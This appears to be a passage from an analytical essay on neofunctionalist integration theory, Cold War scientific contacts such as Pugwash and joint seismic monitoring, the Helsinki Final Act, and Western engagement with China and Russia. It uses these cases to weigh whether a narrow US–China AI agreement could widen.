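Neofunctionalists were also revising the theory. In *A Revised Theory of Regional Integration* (1970), Schmitter dropped the assumption that integration must advance and tried to list the other possible outcomes. *The further development of Neofunctionalism until the early 1970s* (Stumpf, 2010) sets out Schmitter's seven strategies, which depend on whether governments change the range of subjects they handle jointly, the authority of their common body, or both. The examples below assume that Arden and Belmar have created a joint inspectorate for the AI systems that run their ports.

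| Strategy | Subjects | Authority | What Arden and Belmar might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | More | More | Add railways and let the inspectorate shut down unsafe systems |
| Spill-around | More | Unchanged | Add railways and power grids, with no new powers |
| Build-up | Unchanged | More | Let the inspectorate shut down port systems |
| Retrench | Fewer | More | Drop fishing harbours but make other inspections compulsory |
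| Muddle-about | More | Less | Let the inspectors discuss all transport but decide nothing |
| Spill-back | Fewer | Less | Drop most ports and make inspections voluntary |
| Encapsulation | Little change | Little change | Update the reporting form |

Several of these would count as widening in one sense and narrowing in another. The strategies also describe what governments do, not why they do it. For example, Arden might drop fishing harbours because of a trade war, which would be capture by rivalry, or because nobody had found a fault in one for ten years.

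Schmitter thought encapsulation was the most likely result in any given round of decisions, and he explained why in his later restatement. An agency settles into providing a modest service, and its satisfied users do not want to risk that service for something bigger and less certain. The few officials who have learned to work together get used to their procedures and defend them. Outsiders stop paying attention. He pointed to hundreds, perhaps thousands, of such international bodies, and thought they did more to reproduce the system of nation-states than to transform it.

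In Schmitter's model, governments that think they are getting a fair return from an agreement leave it as it is. Those that are somewhat dissatisfied may ask to extend it to more subjects or strengthen its common body, hoping for a better share. Those that are very dissatisfied pull back. Spillover therefore requires members to be moderately disappointed. Schmitter also expected closer contact to make governments more sensitive to how well their partners were doing, which he called "envy". Between rivals, this leaves only a narrow range of dissatisfaction that would produce spillover, because disappointment that might lead friendly governments to improve an agreement could lead hostile ones to leave it.

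Schmitter drew partly on his research in Central America, published in *Central American Integration* (1970). Five countries there built a common market in the 1960s, and trade among them grew quickly. Honduras came to believe that its more industrial neighbours were getting most of the benefit. In July 1969 it fought a short war with El Salvador, and at the end of 1970 it restored tariffs on its neighbours' goods. This resembles the usual course of spill-back as Schmitter described it, in which one country decides that the others are gaining more, defects, and halts the whole process.

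The war had more to do with migrants and land than with the common market. Schmitter reasonably argued that violence over other matters does not refute a theory of integration, but the war does show that growing trade and a shared secretariat were not enough to keep two members at peace. He concluded that countries outside Western Europe were unlikely to expand the range and the authority of their common institutions at the same time, and in 2002 he saw no reason to expect anything different from the newer attempts in Africa.

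Haas went further in *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory* (1975), where he declared the theory he had founded obsolescent. He soon concluded that scholars should study interdependence in general instead of regional integration. According to Schmitter, Haas repeated the verdict in 2001. Yet in his introduction to the 2004 edition of *The Uniting of Europe*, Haas called the neofunctionalist tradition "no longer obsolescent". This retraction was only partial, because he did not revive his old forecast of a political community. Niemann and Schmitter report that he was crediting revised versions of the theory, which drew on later work on institutions.

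### When the public takes an interest

Schmitter expected that as common institutions took on more responsibilities, their decisions would become controversial and citizens would pay more attention to integration. He hoped the controversy would eventually shift people's expectations toward those institutions. In 2002 he admitted that the public had become involved much later than the theory implied, and more often against integration than for it.

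In *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009), Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks argued that a "permissive consensus", under which leaders could make deals without much public attention, had given way to a "constraining dissensus". Voters judged European questions by their national identity as well as their economic interests, and parties found that they could win votes by opposing integration. In 2005 French and Dutch voters rejected a constitutional treaty that their governments had signed, and nobody could have predicted those results from whether the treaty solved a practical problem.

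Domestic pressure against widening an agreement is likely to be stronger in a democracy than in an authoritarian state. An American president who widens an AI agreement with China may face opposition in Congress and at the next election. China's leaders do not face voters, so they may find it easier to widen the agreement if they want to. But they may not want to, and American opposition alone could keep it narrow.

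### The United Nations agencies

Western Europe was an easy place to look for spillover. The United Nations' specialised agencies, which work on areas such as health, labour and development finance, are a better test of Mitrany's idea that governments can separate practical work from politics.

Haas studied the International Labour Organization in *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964). The organisation, founded in 1919, sets standards for working conditions. Each member state sends two delegates from its government, one from its employers and one from its workers, so the interest groups that mattered most to Haas have their own votes. He found that the organisation had taken on new tasks over the years, including technical help for poor countries, but had not gained comparable authority over its members.

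When the Soviet Union rejoined the International Labour Organization in 1954, Western employers immediately objected to the Soviet employers' delegates, arguing that the manager of a state factory was just another government official. The question of who could hold these seats looked procedural, but it was also a large part of what the Cold War was about, and no technical expert could have settled it.

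The quarrel grew in 1970, when the director-general of the International Labour Organization appointed a Soviet official as one of his assistants and the US Congress held back American dues. In 1975 the United States gave two years' notice that it would leave, complaining that some governments controlled their workers' and employers' delegates, that the organisation condemned abuses in some countries while ignoring them in others, and that it spent too much time on politics. The United States left in November 1977 and returned in 1980. The organisation kept working throughout, but more than twenty years of shared membership had done little to reduce political conflict between the Eastern and Western blocs, and had given them another place to conduct it. Grieco cites Walter Galenson's history of the organisation in discussing East–West disputes within international agencies.

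The World Bank is a more successful case of widening. It began by lending for reconstruction after the war, moved on to development, and in 1960 gained an affiliate, the International Development Association, which lends to poor countries on very easy terms. In *Functionalism and World Politics* (1966), James Patrick Sewell doubted that technical need explained this growth. Poor countries had spent the 1950s campaigning for a UN fund in which each of them would have an equal vote. Richer governments preferred to put the money under the Bank, where voting power depends largely on financial contributions. The Bank's work expanded partly because governments were fighting over who would control it. The Soviet Union had stayed out, so the Bank is weak evidence about cooperation between rivals.

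### The conditions neofunctionalists came to require

Comparisons of this kind led neofunctionalists to write into the theory several conditions that they had taken for granted in Western Europe.

In democracies, voters who benefited from European integration could punish leaders who obstructed it, as French farmers tried to do in 1965. An AI pact between the United States and China would have that kind of support in at most one of the two countries.

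European citizens were also free to organise at home and across borders. Chinese companies and scientists can try to persuade officials in private, but they cannot form an independent alliance with American colleagues and campaign against their government's policy. Schmitter notes that even in Europe, cross-border organisation was slower and patchier than the theory predicted.

A common secretariat is the easiest condition for two rivals to meet, since they can create one by signing a document, but it might not do much for them. Schmitter found that the Commission pushed for integration only sporadically, and that its success depended on who was president and how much support he had from the most important governments. A secretariat that answered to Washington and Beijing would need the support of both.

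NATO dealt with external security, and the six members trusted one another not to use force. Schmitter argues that this made them less concerned about who gained more (a low *k* in Grieco's formula). The United States and China, however, regard each other as military threats, and no third organisation protects them both. This is probably the most serious difference between the two cases, because a new joint body would do little to remove that fear.

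These conditions may not hold in every case, because scholars drew them from a small number of regional experiments, most of them between neighbours. None of those cases closely resembles two nuclear-armed rivals with large AI industries. Spillover in Schmitter's full sense, with more subjects and more authority, needs most of the conditions, while spill-around needs far fewer. Schmitter thought spill-around was an easy strategy because governments can usually find another uncontroversial subject. Arden and Belmar achieved it without a joint secretariat or a free press in Belmar.

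## Did technical and diplomatic contact help to change the Soviet Union?

The Soviet Union met almost none of the conditions that neofunctionalists came to consider necessary. Yet between 1985 and 1991 its government let foreign inspectors onto its missile bases, gave up control of Eastern Europe and allowed contested elections. By 1985, Western and Soviet scientists had been meeting for almost thirty years. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that these meetings helped moderates prevail over hard-liners. If he is right, this is the best historical case of narrow contact changing an authoritarian state.

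### The Pugwash scientists

In July 1957, twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. The conferences that followed became a regular unofficial channel, though they were not entirely unofficial on the Soviet side. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) cites a January 1960 letter from party records in which the Soviet Academy of Sciences proposed to the Central Committee that a delegation attend a Pugwash meeting on nuclear tests. The party's Secretariat dealt with the proposal the following month.

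Party control also meant that the delegates had officials to report to. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) quotes a 1972 Soviet assessment that the meetings were valuable because the participants understood the problems and could "unofficially inform" the government bodies responsible. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a senior Soviet participant, credited Pugwash proposals with six agreements, including the partial test ban of 1963 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. He was assessing his own movement for his superiors, so he may have overstated its influence.

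The ABM Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences, offers the clearest evidence that these contacts influenced Soviet policy. In 1964 American scientists told Soviet colleagues that such defences would not stop a determined opponent, according to Frank von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989). The opponent could build more missiles, leaving both countries with larger arsenals and no more safety. Millionshchikov and the physicist Lev Artsimovich took the argument to their government, but the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still argued for missile defence when he met President Lyndon Johnson in 1967. By 1972 the United States had begun building its own system, which gave Moscow a more pressing reason to want limits. The scientists' talks probably helped Soviet leaders understand the bargain, but they can't be the only reason those leaders accepted it.

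Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traced the argument to an "epistemic community" of American strategists and scientists. An epistemic community is a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and whose knowledge governments rely on. Nobody had experience of controlling a nuclear war, so leaders depended on theories, and this community supplied the theory that enemies could make each other safer by limiting certain weapons. Its members belonged to several factions, which cooperated mainly because they had the same opponents. Political leaders adopted some of their ideas, and the ideas that lasted spread abroad.

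On this account, Soviet officials learned an American way of thinking about weapons without having to adopt American ideas about government. A Soviet general could accept that missile defences fuelled the arms race and still believe that the Communist Party should rule indefinitely.

### Détente and the break after Afghanistan

The summit that produced the ABM Treaty also produced agreements on space, health, the environment and other scientific work. The most famous result was the Apollo–Soyuz mission of July 1975, in which an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. Engineers from the two countries designed a docking mechanism together, and the Soviet side had to explain to NASA the 1971 accident that killed three cosmonauts. The Soviets were open about a sensitive subject, but this openness did not extend beyond the project. In 1977 the two governments agreed to study another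 joint mission, but they did not pursue it. American and Russian spacecraft did not dock again until 1995, after the Soviet Union had dissolved in 1991.

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, founded near Vienna in 1972, was closer to what Mitrany had in mind. Its members were scientific organisations, not governments, from twelve countries in both blocs, and its staff studied shared problems such as energy, water and pollution. In the 1980s they built a computer model of acid rain that European governments later used to negotiate cuts in sulphur emissions. The historian Eglė Rindzevičiūtė argues in *The Power of Systems* (2016) that such work also gave Soviet policy experts habits, such as sharing data, that fitted badly with a closed political system. If she is right, the work changed some values, though among a small group of specialists.

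The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 disrupted much of this contact. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet Space Research Institute, recalled in Project Save the World's *When Soviet and American Scientists Worked Together* that the invasion interrupted all regular contacts. President Jimmy Carter cut back official exchanges. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in 1981, President Ronald Reagan let several of the science agreements expire, and the US National Academy of Sciences left the institute near Vienna, though a private American academy took over the membership.

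After the Soviet government exiled Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, to the closed city of Gorky in January 1980, many Western scientists refused to cooperate with Soviet institutions until the government treated him and imprisoned colleagues better. This was issue linkage, which makes cooperation on one subject depend on conduct on another. Evangelista lists it among the things that could hinder work on arms control.

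Pugwash kept meeting, the institute stayed open, and American and Soviet earth scientists continued productive joint research into the 1980s. The hotline between the two capitals and the naval agreement on incidents at sea also remained in place. Political rivalry had disrupted the programmes that depended most on presidents, and those that remained were mostly insulated from it. They had not prevented the invasion or the new arms race, but they had given people on both sides contacts they could call.

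### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for space-based missile defence. A group of Soviet scientists led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov wrote an open letter asking whether their American colleagues had changed their minds about missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists replied that it had not, and the two groups began to visit each other, as von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) recount in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*. In December 1984 Velikhov accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev, a rising member of the Soviet leadership, to Britain. When Gorbachev took power the following March, Velikhov became a close adviser.

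Gorbachev's first arms control initiative was to stop Soviet nuclear tests from 6 August 1985. The 1963 test ban treaty had left underground tests legal, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the United States had wanted up to five inspections a year inside the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government had refused. American opponents of a ban also claimed that the Soviet Union could hide a test by exploding the bomb in a huge cavern.

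Seismologists thought that instruments close to the test sites, tuned to higher frequencies than those used to study earthquakes, would make cheating much harder. A Norwegian station had shown the advantage of higher frequencies in 1979. A distant earthquake dominated its recording at lower frequencies, but a half-kiloton test in Kazakhstan stood out clearly at higher ones.

At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that his organisation and the Soviet Academy set up joint seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov got his government's approval over a weekend. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July and began setting up three stations around the Semipalatinsk site. Their Soviet colleagues had to wait two years to visit Nevada.

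That weekend illustrates Evangelista's main argument. In a centralised state few outsiders can reach the leader, but one who does can change policy quickly, because other institutions have little power to block it. In the United States, outsiders had many more ways to influence policy, but many more institutions could block them. The House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to require a halt to all but the smallest nuclear tests if the Soviet Union reciprocated, but supporters needed another six years to win enough support in the Senate. As Soviet politics opened up after 1989, the scientists became freer to promote their policies but less able to get the government to carry them out.

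Haas expected cooperation to depend on open elites and interest groups, so he would have found it odd that it advanced here through a friend of the general secretary. The finding also counts against the simple view that cooperation widens into agreement on values, since the scientists had the most influence on arms policy while the state was still closed and lost some of it as the state became freer.

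Evangelista planned his research to include issues on which no such network was active and cases in which Soviet policy did not become more moderate, so he did not study only successes. Herbert Abrams, reviewing the book in 2001, found the case strong but said only that Gorbachev's proposals were "at least in part" a product of these groups. There is less written evidence than one would like. Russian Peace and Democracy's interview notes, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, record that he had found less in the Soviet archives than he might have hoped, though he has since said in an H-Diplo/ISSF forum that newer research gives a much richer account. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran are describing their own achievements.

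Political change in the Soviet Union also produced some of the technical cooperation, which is the reverse of what functionalists expected. Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing eleven months before the Americans arrived in Kazakhstan, and he resumed in February 1987 because Washington had not joined him. Von Hippel (2013), in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, writes that the Soviet advisers sought American partners because they knew their initiatives would also have to work in Washington. They already wanted a change of policy, and the contact made it more believable abroad. Velikhov also took American congressmen to a disputed radar in Siberia in 1987. Von Hippel and colleagues describe these visits as a use of *glasnost*, or openness, Gorbachev's policy for reforming Soviet politics.

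Still, the monitoring probably had some effect of its own. Soviet governments had long treated inspectors as spies, but in this small trial foreigners worked near a weapons site without disaster. In December 1987 Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles and allowed inspections on Soviet soil. This is the closest thing to spillover in this history, although a leader who wanted both the monitoring and the treaty could have signed the treaty anyway.

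### The bargain at Helsinki

Human rights entered East–West diplomacy by another route. The Soviet Union had long wanted a European conference that would confirm the continent's postwar borders. When talks began in the early 1970s, West European diplomats insisted on promises about human rights and freer movement of people and information. Henry Kissinger, who ran American foreign policy, showed little interest at first. Milán Pap (2025), reviewing a recent collection on the subject, notes that its editors object to the "Kissingerization" of Cold War history and want more attention paid to middle-ranking diplomats and activists.

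Thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act, a political declaration with no court to enforce it, on 1 August 1975. Moscow got a promise that frontiers were inviolable, and the West got a commitment to respect human rights, including freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The signatories also promised not to intervene in one another's internal affairs and agreed to meet again in 1977 to review progress. Lawrence LeBlanc (2002), reviewing *The Helsinki Effect*, recalls that people widely assumed non-intervention would prevail if it conflicted with human rights. Soviet leaders evidently thought so too, since their newspapers printed the whole text.

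Soviet dissidents used the Helsinki Final Act to ask their government to keep a promise its leader had made in public. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a few others in Moscow formed a group to record violations of the Act and report them to the governments that had signed it. Similar groups appeared in other Soviet republics, and in January 1977 the Czechoslovak dissidents of Charter 77 also cited the Act. At the review meetings, Western diplomats could now raise the cases of individual prisoners and point to the text when Soviet delegates complained of interference.

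Daniel Thomas, in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), claims that the human rights norms in the 1975 Helsinki Final Act contributed directly to the fall of communism. He argues that they changed the agenda of East–West relations and gave scattered opposition groups a common platform. His interviews with dozens of officials and activists on both sides are good evidence of how they used the text, though the activists may well overrate a document they devoted years to.

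The Final Act did little to protect Soviet dissidents in its first ten years. Police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp. The Moscow group disbanded in September 1982 because so few of its members were still free. Other countries' experience also shows that the text was neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for political change. Romania signed, but its dictatorship allowed almost no organised dissent until it fell in 1989. Albania was the only European state that refused to take part, and its communist government still lost power within a few years of the others. Albania is not a clean test, though, because Albanians had by then seen what happened to their neighbours. Thomas's argument is more persuasive for Czechoslovakia and Poland, where opposition groups survived long enough to negotiate with the regime.

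Even if Thomas is entirely right, Helsinki is not an example of a technical agreement that grew into a wider one by itself, because its values were in the text from the start. Western governments had made them one of their conditions for recognising borders. Orlov could quote the Final Act's human rights principle to his own government, whereas no dissident needed its long section on trade, science and the environment. As Bessent described it, the military AI pledge that Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen contains no similar principle for a Chinese dissident to quote.

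### Economic decline and a new leader

The main rival explanation is that the Soviet Union could no longer afford its foreign policy. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth (2000) argued that earlier scholars had underestimated the economic pressure. In their account, the Soviet economy was falling behind sooner and faster than those scholars had thought, and Soviet industry's isolation was becoming more costly as Western firms spread production across many countries. Yegor Ligachev, a conservative in the leadership, put the military budget at 18% of national income.

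Brooks and Wohlforth did not deny that Gorbachev's advisers had new ideas, but argued that these ideas were largely *endogenous*, meaning that their effects mostly reflected the changing economy. Suppose a physicist comes home from a Pugwash meeting convinced that the arms race is wasteful, and a minister agrees with him. If the minister agrees only because the money has run out, the meeting made very little difference.

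One way to separate the two explanations is to look at officials who had little exposure to Western ideas or resisted them. If contact was decisive, they should have favoured a different course. In *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research* (2002), Brooks and Wohlforth report that hard-liners saw much the same economic trends as reformers and never produced a coherent alternative to cutting back. Their critic Robert English had offered General Makhmut Gareev as a counterexample, but Gareev turned out to have favoured leaving costly commitments in the Third World, shrinking the armed forces and reducing the Soviet presence in Eastern Europe. He also wanted a crash programme in military technology, but by Gorbachev's estimate 80% of Soviet spending on science already went to the military. This is good evidence that some retreat was likely regardless of who had been talking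 to the Americans.

The timing partly supports the same conclusion. The Pugwash meetings began in 1957, so they cannot by themselves explain a turn in the late 1980s. Gorbachev's three predecessors had each tried to restrain military spending, and his own boldest moves came only after his first economic reforms had failed. *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (English, 2002) defends the influence of Gorbachev and his fellow "new thinkers" and argues that he had intended radical change all along. Brooks and Wohlforth doubt that memoirs can establish what he intended. But the first test moratorium came within five months of his taking office, after a change of leader but little change in the economy.

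The details of Soviet policy favour the contact explanation. A shortage of money gives a government reason to buy fewer missiles, but not much reason to invite American seismologists to Kazakhstan. Thomas Risse-Kappen argued more generally in *Ideas do not float freely* (1994) that the usual theories could not account for the specific content of the Soviet change. Brooks and Wohlforth partly concede this when they say that explaining one concession on missiles is different from explaining a whole strategy of retrenchment.

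The influence of American contacts on Soviet policy is not always easy to trace. In April 1985 Jeremy Stone, the head of the Federation of American Scientists, told his hosts in Moscow to stop making arms cuts conditional on limits to Reagan's missile defence, because cuts would destroy political support for it. Gorbachev dropped that condition for medium-range missiles only in February 1987. Sakharov, newly back from exile, had just argued for a similar change at a forum in Moscow. According to Sakharov's account in Time's *Of Arms and Reforms*, Velikhov, the adviser with the best American contacts, argued at length against some of his ideas.

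In Eastern Europe the two explanations fit together better than their tone suggests. Brooks and Wohlforth write that Gorbachev would have been happy to keep the region if its citizens had not organised to overthrow their governments. But Moscow had become less willing to pay for control. Their theory explains why Moscow did not send in tanks in 1989, but it explains less about why there were organised citizens ready to protest. Thomas's account of the dissidents helps to explain that.

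The most reasonable reading is that Soviet decline made some retreat probable, and that Gorbachev and the people he listened to largely decided what form it took. Brooks and Wohlforth claim only that retrenchment was the most likely response, and English accepts that economic necessity was Gorbachev's best argument with sceptics in the leadership. On this reading, technical contact deserves much of the credit for how the two governments verified their agreements, but little for the introduction of contested elections.

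Evangelista is cautious about applying the history to China. The Soviet economy was smaller than the American one and fell further behind from the 1970s, while China's has been catching up. Soviet and American scientists met so rarely that each meeting was important. Chinese and American scientists have had far more contact, so a conversation about arms control is less significant. He leaves open whether any Chinese scientist has the kind of access to the leadership that Velikhov had.

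## Did engagement liberalise China and Russia?

After the Cold War, Western countries had far more contact with China and Russia than the Pugwash scientists had with their Soviet colleagues. Companies invested, students went abroad in large numbers, and both states joined most of the main international institutions. The engagement thesis was that this contact would make the two countries more liberal or more cooperative.

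Supporters of engagement made a strong prediction, that the political systems of China and Russia would liberalise, and a weaker one, that their governments would only have to accept the existing rules of trade and security, whatever they did at home. Officials often made both predictions in the same speech, which is partly why people still disagree about whether the policy failed.

### What officials predicted

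President Bill Clinton gave the best-known statement of the strong form in March 2000. China was about to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules for most international trade, and Clinton wanted Congress to grant it permanent normal trading status. In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* (2000), he argued that by joining, China would be importing "one of democracy's most cherished values, economic freedom". He predicted that once people had the power to realise their dreams, they would "demand a greater say". He also compared Beijing's efforts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to the wall.

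He also hedged, saying in the same speech that membership would not create a free society overnight or guarantee political reform. A week earlier, in *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate* (2000), he had admitted that nobody knew what China would be like in twenty years. In San Jose that April, he spoke only of increasing the chances of a more open and democratic China.

His trade representative, Charlene Barshefsky, made a claim about spillover that was closer to Haas's. In *China's WTO Accession in American Pacific Strategy* (2000), she expected China's acceptance of trade rules to set a precedent for accepting international standards in many other fields.

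By 2005 China was in the WTO, and the US deputy secretary of state, Robert Zoellick, thought membership was no longer enough. In *Whither China*, Zoellick (2005) urged China to become a "responsible stakeholder" that would help sustain the international system it had profited from. He wanted China to press North Korea to give up nuclear weapons, stop the theft of intellectual property and take some responsibility for the crisis in Sudan, where it bought oil. In later remarks published by the Carnegie Endowment (2019), he recalled stressing the "norms" of integration and not just its "forms".

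Zoellick held the strong form as well as this weak one. "Closed politics cannot be a permanent feature of Chinese society," he said, because better-off citizens would want more influence over their future. He suggested extending village elections to counties and provinces. He also thought that a relationship based only on common interests would have shallow roots, so he would not have been satisfied with a modus vivendi.

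Germany had its own version, *Wandel durch Handel*, or change through trade. The phrase echoed "change through rapprochement", which the Social Democrat Egon Bahr had proposed in 1963 as a way of dealing with East Germany. West Germany began exchanging steel pipes for Soviet gas in 1970, and later governments applied the same thinking to Russia. In 2008 the foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, offered Moscow a "partnership for modernisation", with cooperation on law, health, education and energy efficiency. German leaders hoped that a modernising Russia would need the rule of law. They also thought that a Russia dependent on German customers would have too much to lose from a conflict, whether or not its political principles changed.

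### From trade to a greater say

Clinton argued that foreign competition would shrink China's state-owned industries, and that people who no longer relied on the state for their jobs, homes and news would be harder to control. They would then demand rights, he argued, and the government would eventually have to grant them.

If an official in 2000 thought that each of the four steps was 70% likely once the previous one had happened, the chance of all four would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. The official could therefore find every step plausible and still expect China to remain a one-party state.

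The first step largely happened. *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* (Johnston, 2019) reports that China's tariffs are much lower than in the 1990s, and that the biggest drop followed WTO entry. China's total trade in goods grew from about $0.5 trillion in 2001 to about $6.2 trillion in 2024. Private firms came to employ most urban workers, although the state kept control of banking, energy and other central industries.

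The second step happened only in part. Clinton was right that the government would stop being everyone's "employer, landlord, shopkeeper, and nanny", but the Communist Party found other ways to keep control. In the early 2000s it began admitting private entrepreneurs, which gave many of the people expected to demand change a stake in the existing system. It also set up party cells inside private companies and built an internet that is commercially lively but heavily censored.

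There is some evidence for the third step. Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, cites surveys finding that young educated city-dwellers, people with experience of the outside world and employees of joint ventures tend to be more liberal and less nationalistic. He concludes that engagement did liberalise social attitudes, as its supporters had predicted. The surveys are weaker evidence of cause than he suggests, because people who already hold liberal views may be more likely to travel or to apply for a job at a joint venture. Holding liberal views also does not mean that someone will organise to demand the vote.

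The fourth step failed, and Clinton's own example shows why it was always doubtful. The city of Shenyang had responded to protests over lost jobs and benefits by allowing limited local elections, in which the party chose the candidates and decided who could vote. A party official said that "to improve social control" they had to let the masses have a say. Clinton predicted that the official would be unable to put the "genie of freedom" back in the bottle. The official was closer to the truth, because the party kept the elections it found useful and tightened its hold on them. Party rules from 2019, for example, called for the village party secretary to serve as the elected village head too.

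Zoellick had pointed to strikes and rural riots as signs of growing pressure for reform. Chinese people still protest, and in 2025 officials cracked down on "small but multiplying protests", according to Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). Such pressure can persist for decades without producing reform if the government is able and willing to suppress it.

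Supporters of engagement did have precedents. George W. Bush, as a candidate in 1999, mentioned Chile and Taiwan, and Zoellick added South Korea. All three became democracies after periods of fast growth. But Taiwan and South Korea, unlike China, relied on the United States for their defence, so their rulers had reason to worry about American disapproval. In a wider comparison, Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi had already found in 1997 that growing richer does not make a dictatorship more likely to become a democracy, although democracies are more likely to survive in richer countries.

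The argument had a different weakness in Russia. Much of the trade was in oil and gas, and that money goes first to the state and a few large companies, so it does little to create a middle class independent of the government. Russia still developed such a middle class, and in December 2011 tens of thousands of people in Moscow protested against a rigged parliamentary election, demanding rights as the thesis predicted. President Vladimir Putin's government put protesters on trial and in July 2012, a month before Russia joined the WTO, passed a law requiring many groups with foreign funding to register as "foreign agents".

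### What the scores show

Freedom House, an American organisation, has rated political rights and civil liberties around the world since the 1970s. Its older ratings run from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free), and its newer scores run from 0 (least free) to 100 (most free).

| Country and institution | Joined | Political rights that year (1–7) | Civil liberties that year (1–7) | Score for 2025 (0–100) |
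|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, WTO | 2001 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Russia, Council of Europe | 1996 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Russia, WTO | 2012 | 6 | 5 | 12 |

China already had the worst possible rating for political rights when it joined the WTO, so its rating could not fall further. Freedom House's newer scores can show a decline. Since the 2017 edition, China's score has fallen from 15 to 9 and Russia's from 20 to 12. Using V-Dem's data, Johnston found essentially no change in China's political and civil rights over the years of engagement, and considerable regression in some areas under Xi, including the mass internment of Uyghurs.

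American goods trade with China rose from about $120 billion in 2001 to about $690 billion in 2022. German trade with Russia rose from about €21 billion in 2000 to about €80 billion in 2012. Over the same years, Russia's rating for political rights worsened from 5 to 6, on a scale where a higher number means fewer rights.

These figures show that more trade does not always bring more freedom, but trade may still have had an effect. With only two countries to compare, nobody can tell whether it kept China from becoming even more repressive or made things worse by paying for the police and the censors.

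The Council of Europe is a stronger test of engagement than the WTO, because its purpose is to protect human rights and democracy. When Russia ratified the Council's human rights convention in 1998, Russians gained the right to take their government to a court in Strasbourg, and many thousands did. The government often paid the compensation the court ordered without changing the practice behind the complaint. A 2015 law let Russia's constitutional court declare Strasbourg rulings unenforceable. The Council expelled Russia in March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Unlike the WTO, the Council had liberal values in its rules and judges to apply them, but it still could not stop a member from becoming a dictatorship.

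Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine also ended Germany's policy of "change through trade". Russia supplied more than half of Germany's imported gas in 2021, and the German government had approved a second Baltic pipeline, Nord Stream 2, after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Steinmeier, by then Germany's president, admitted in April 2022 that sticking with the pipeline had been a mistake. Trade had given Putin something to lose, as German leaders intended, but he was willing to lose it. He may also have expected Germany's need for gas to limit its response.

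### The argument over failure

American opinion had turned against engagement with China before Russia invaded Ukraine. According to Axios' *Jim Mann details why "engagement" with China failed* (2018), the journalist James Mann asked in 2007 what would happen if, in twenty-five or thirty years, China were fully integrated into the world economy but "entirely undemocratic". In January 2018 the US Trade Representative said that the United States had "erred in supporting China's entry into the WTO", a statement that Cato Unbound's *Perhaps No One Lost China* (2018) called remarkable.

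Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, two former Obama administration officials, made the most influential case that year in *The China Reckoning*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that Americans of nearly every school of thought had overestimated their ability to shape China, and that "diplomatic and commercial engagement have not brought political and economic openness." Americans had expected trade to open the economy, but Beijing kept subsidising state firms and favoured industries. They had expected growth to open politics, but Xi tightened the party's control. They had also expected international institutions to win China over, and American military strength to discourage it from challenging its neighbours, but it built and armed artificial islands in the South China Sea.

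Johnston replied in 2019 that this account misdescribed both the policy and its results. He argued that officials never judged engagement mainly by whether it liberalised China's government. Madeleine Albright, Clinton's secretary of state, told the Senate in 1997 that progress on human rights would be gradual at best and was "by no means inevitable". Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, said that commercial diplomacy was not an adequate human rights policy. Chas Freeman, who had worked on China under several presidents, recalled that American policy was aimed almost entirely at China's behaviour abroad.

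Johnston is right that officials hedged, but he explains away some of their bolder statements. In early 1997 Clinton compared the spread of liberty in China to the fall of the Berlin Wall and added, "I just think it's inevitable." Johnston reads this as being about pressure building inside China, not about democracy. But in his March 2000 speech Clinton said that innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand". Together with Zoellick's remark about closed politics, this suggests that senior officials did expect political change and were cautious mainly about its timing. They may also have exaggerated that expectation in public to win votes in Congress.

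Berger and Clinton said that change in China would need outside support for the human rights struggle there as well as pressure from within. Johnston finds that the United States provided little of that support. Winston Lord, a former ambassador to Beijing, testified that Clinton had undermined the State Department's human rights work for the sake of trade. The record is therefore a poor test of whether trade combined with sustained pressure would work. Pressure alone had also achieved little. In 1993 Clinton made China's trading status conditional on progress on human rights, but he dropped the condition a year later even though China had made little progress.

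Johnston's second argument supports the weak form of the thesis. He argues that there are separate international orders for territory, trade, arms control, human rights and other subjects, rather than a single "rules-based order" that a state either accepts or opposes, and that China treats them differently. China strongly supports the United Nations and the principle of sovereignty, moderately supports trade rules, and opposes international standards for how governments treat their own citizens. In 1997 Clinton listed six areas in which he hoped engagement would draw China in. Johnston thinks China became more supportive of existing rules in five of them, including arms control, counterterrorism and the environment, but not in human rights.

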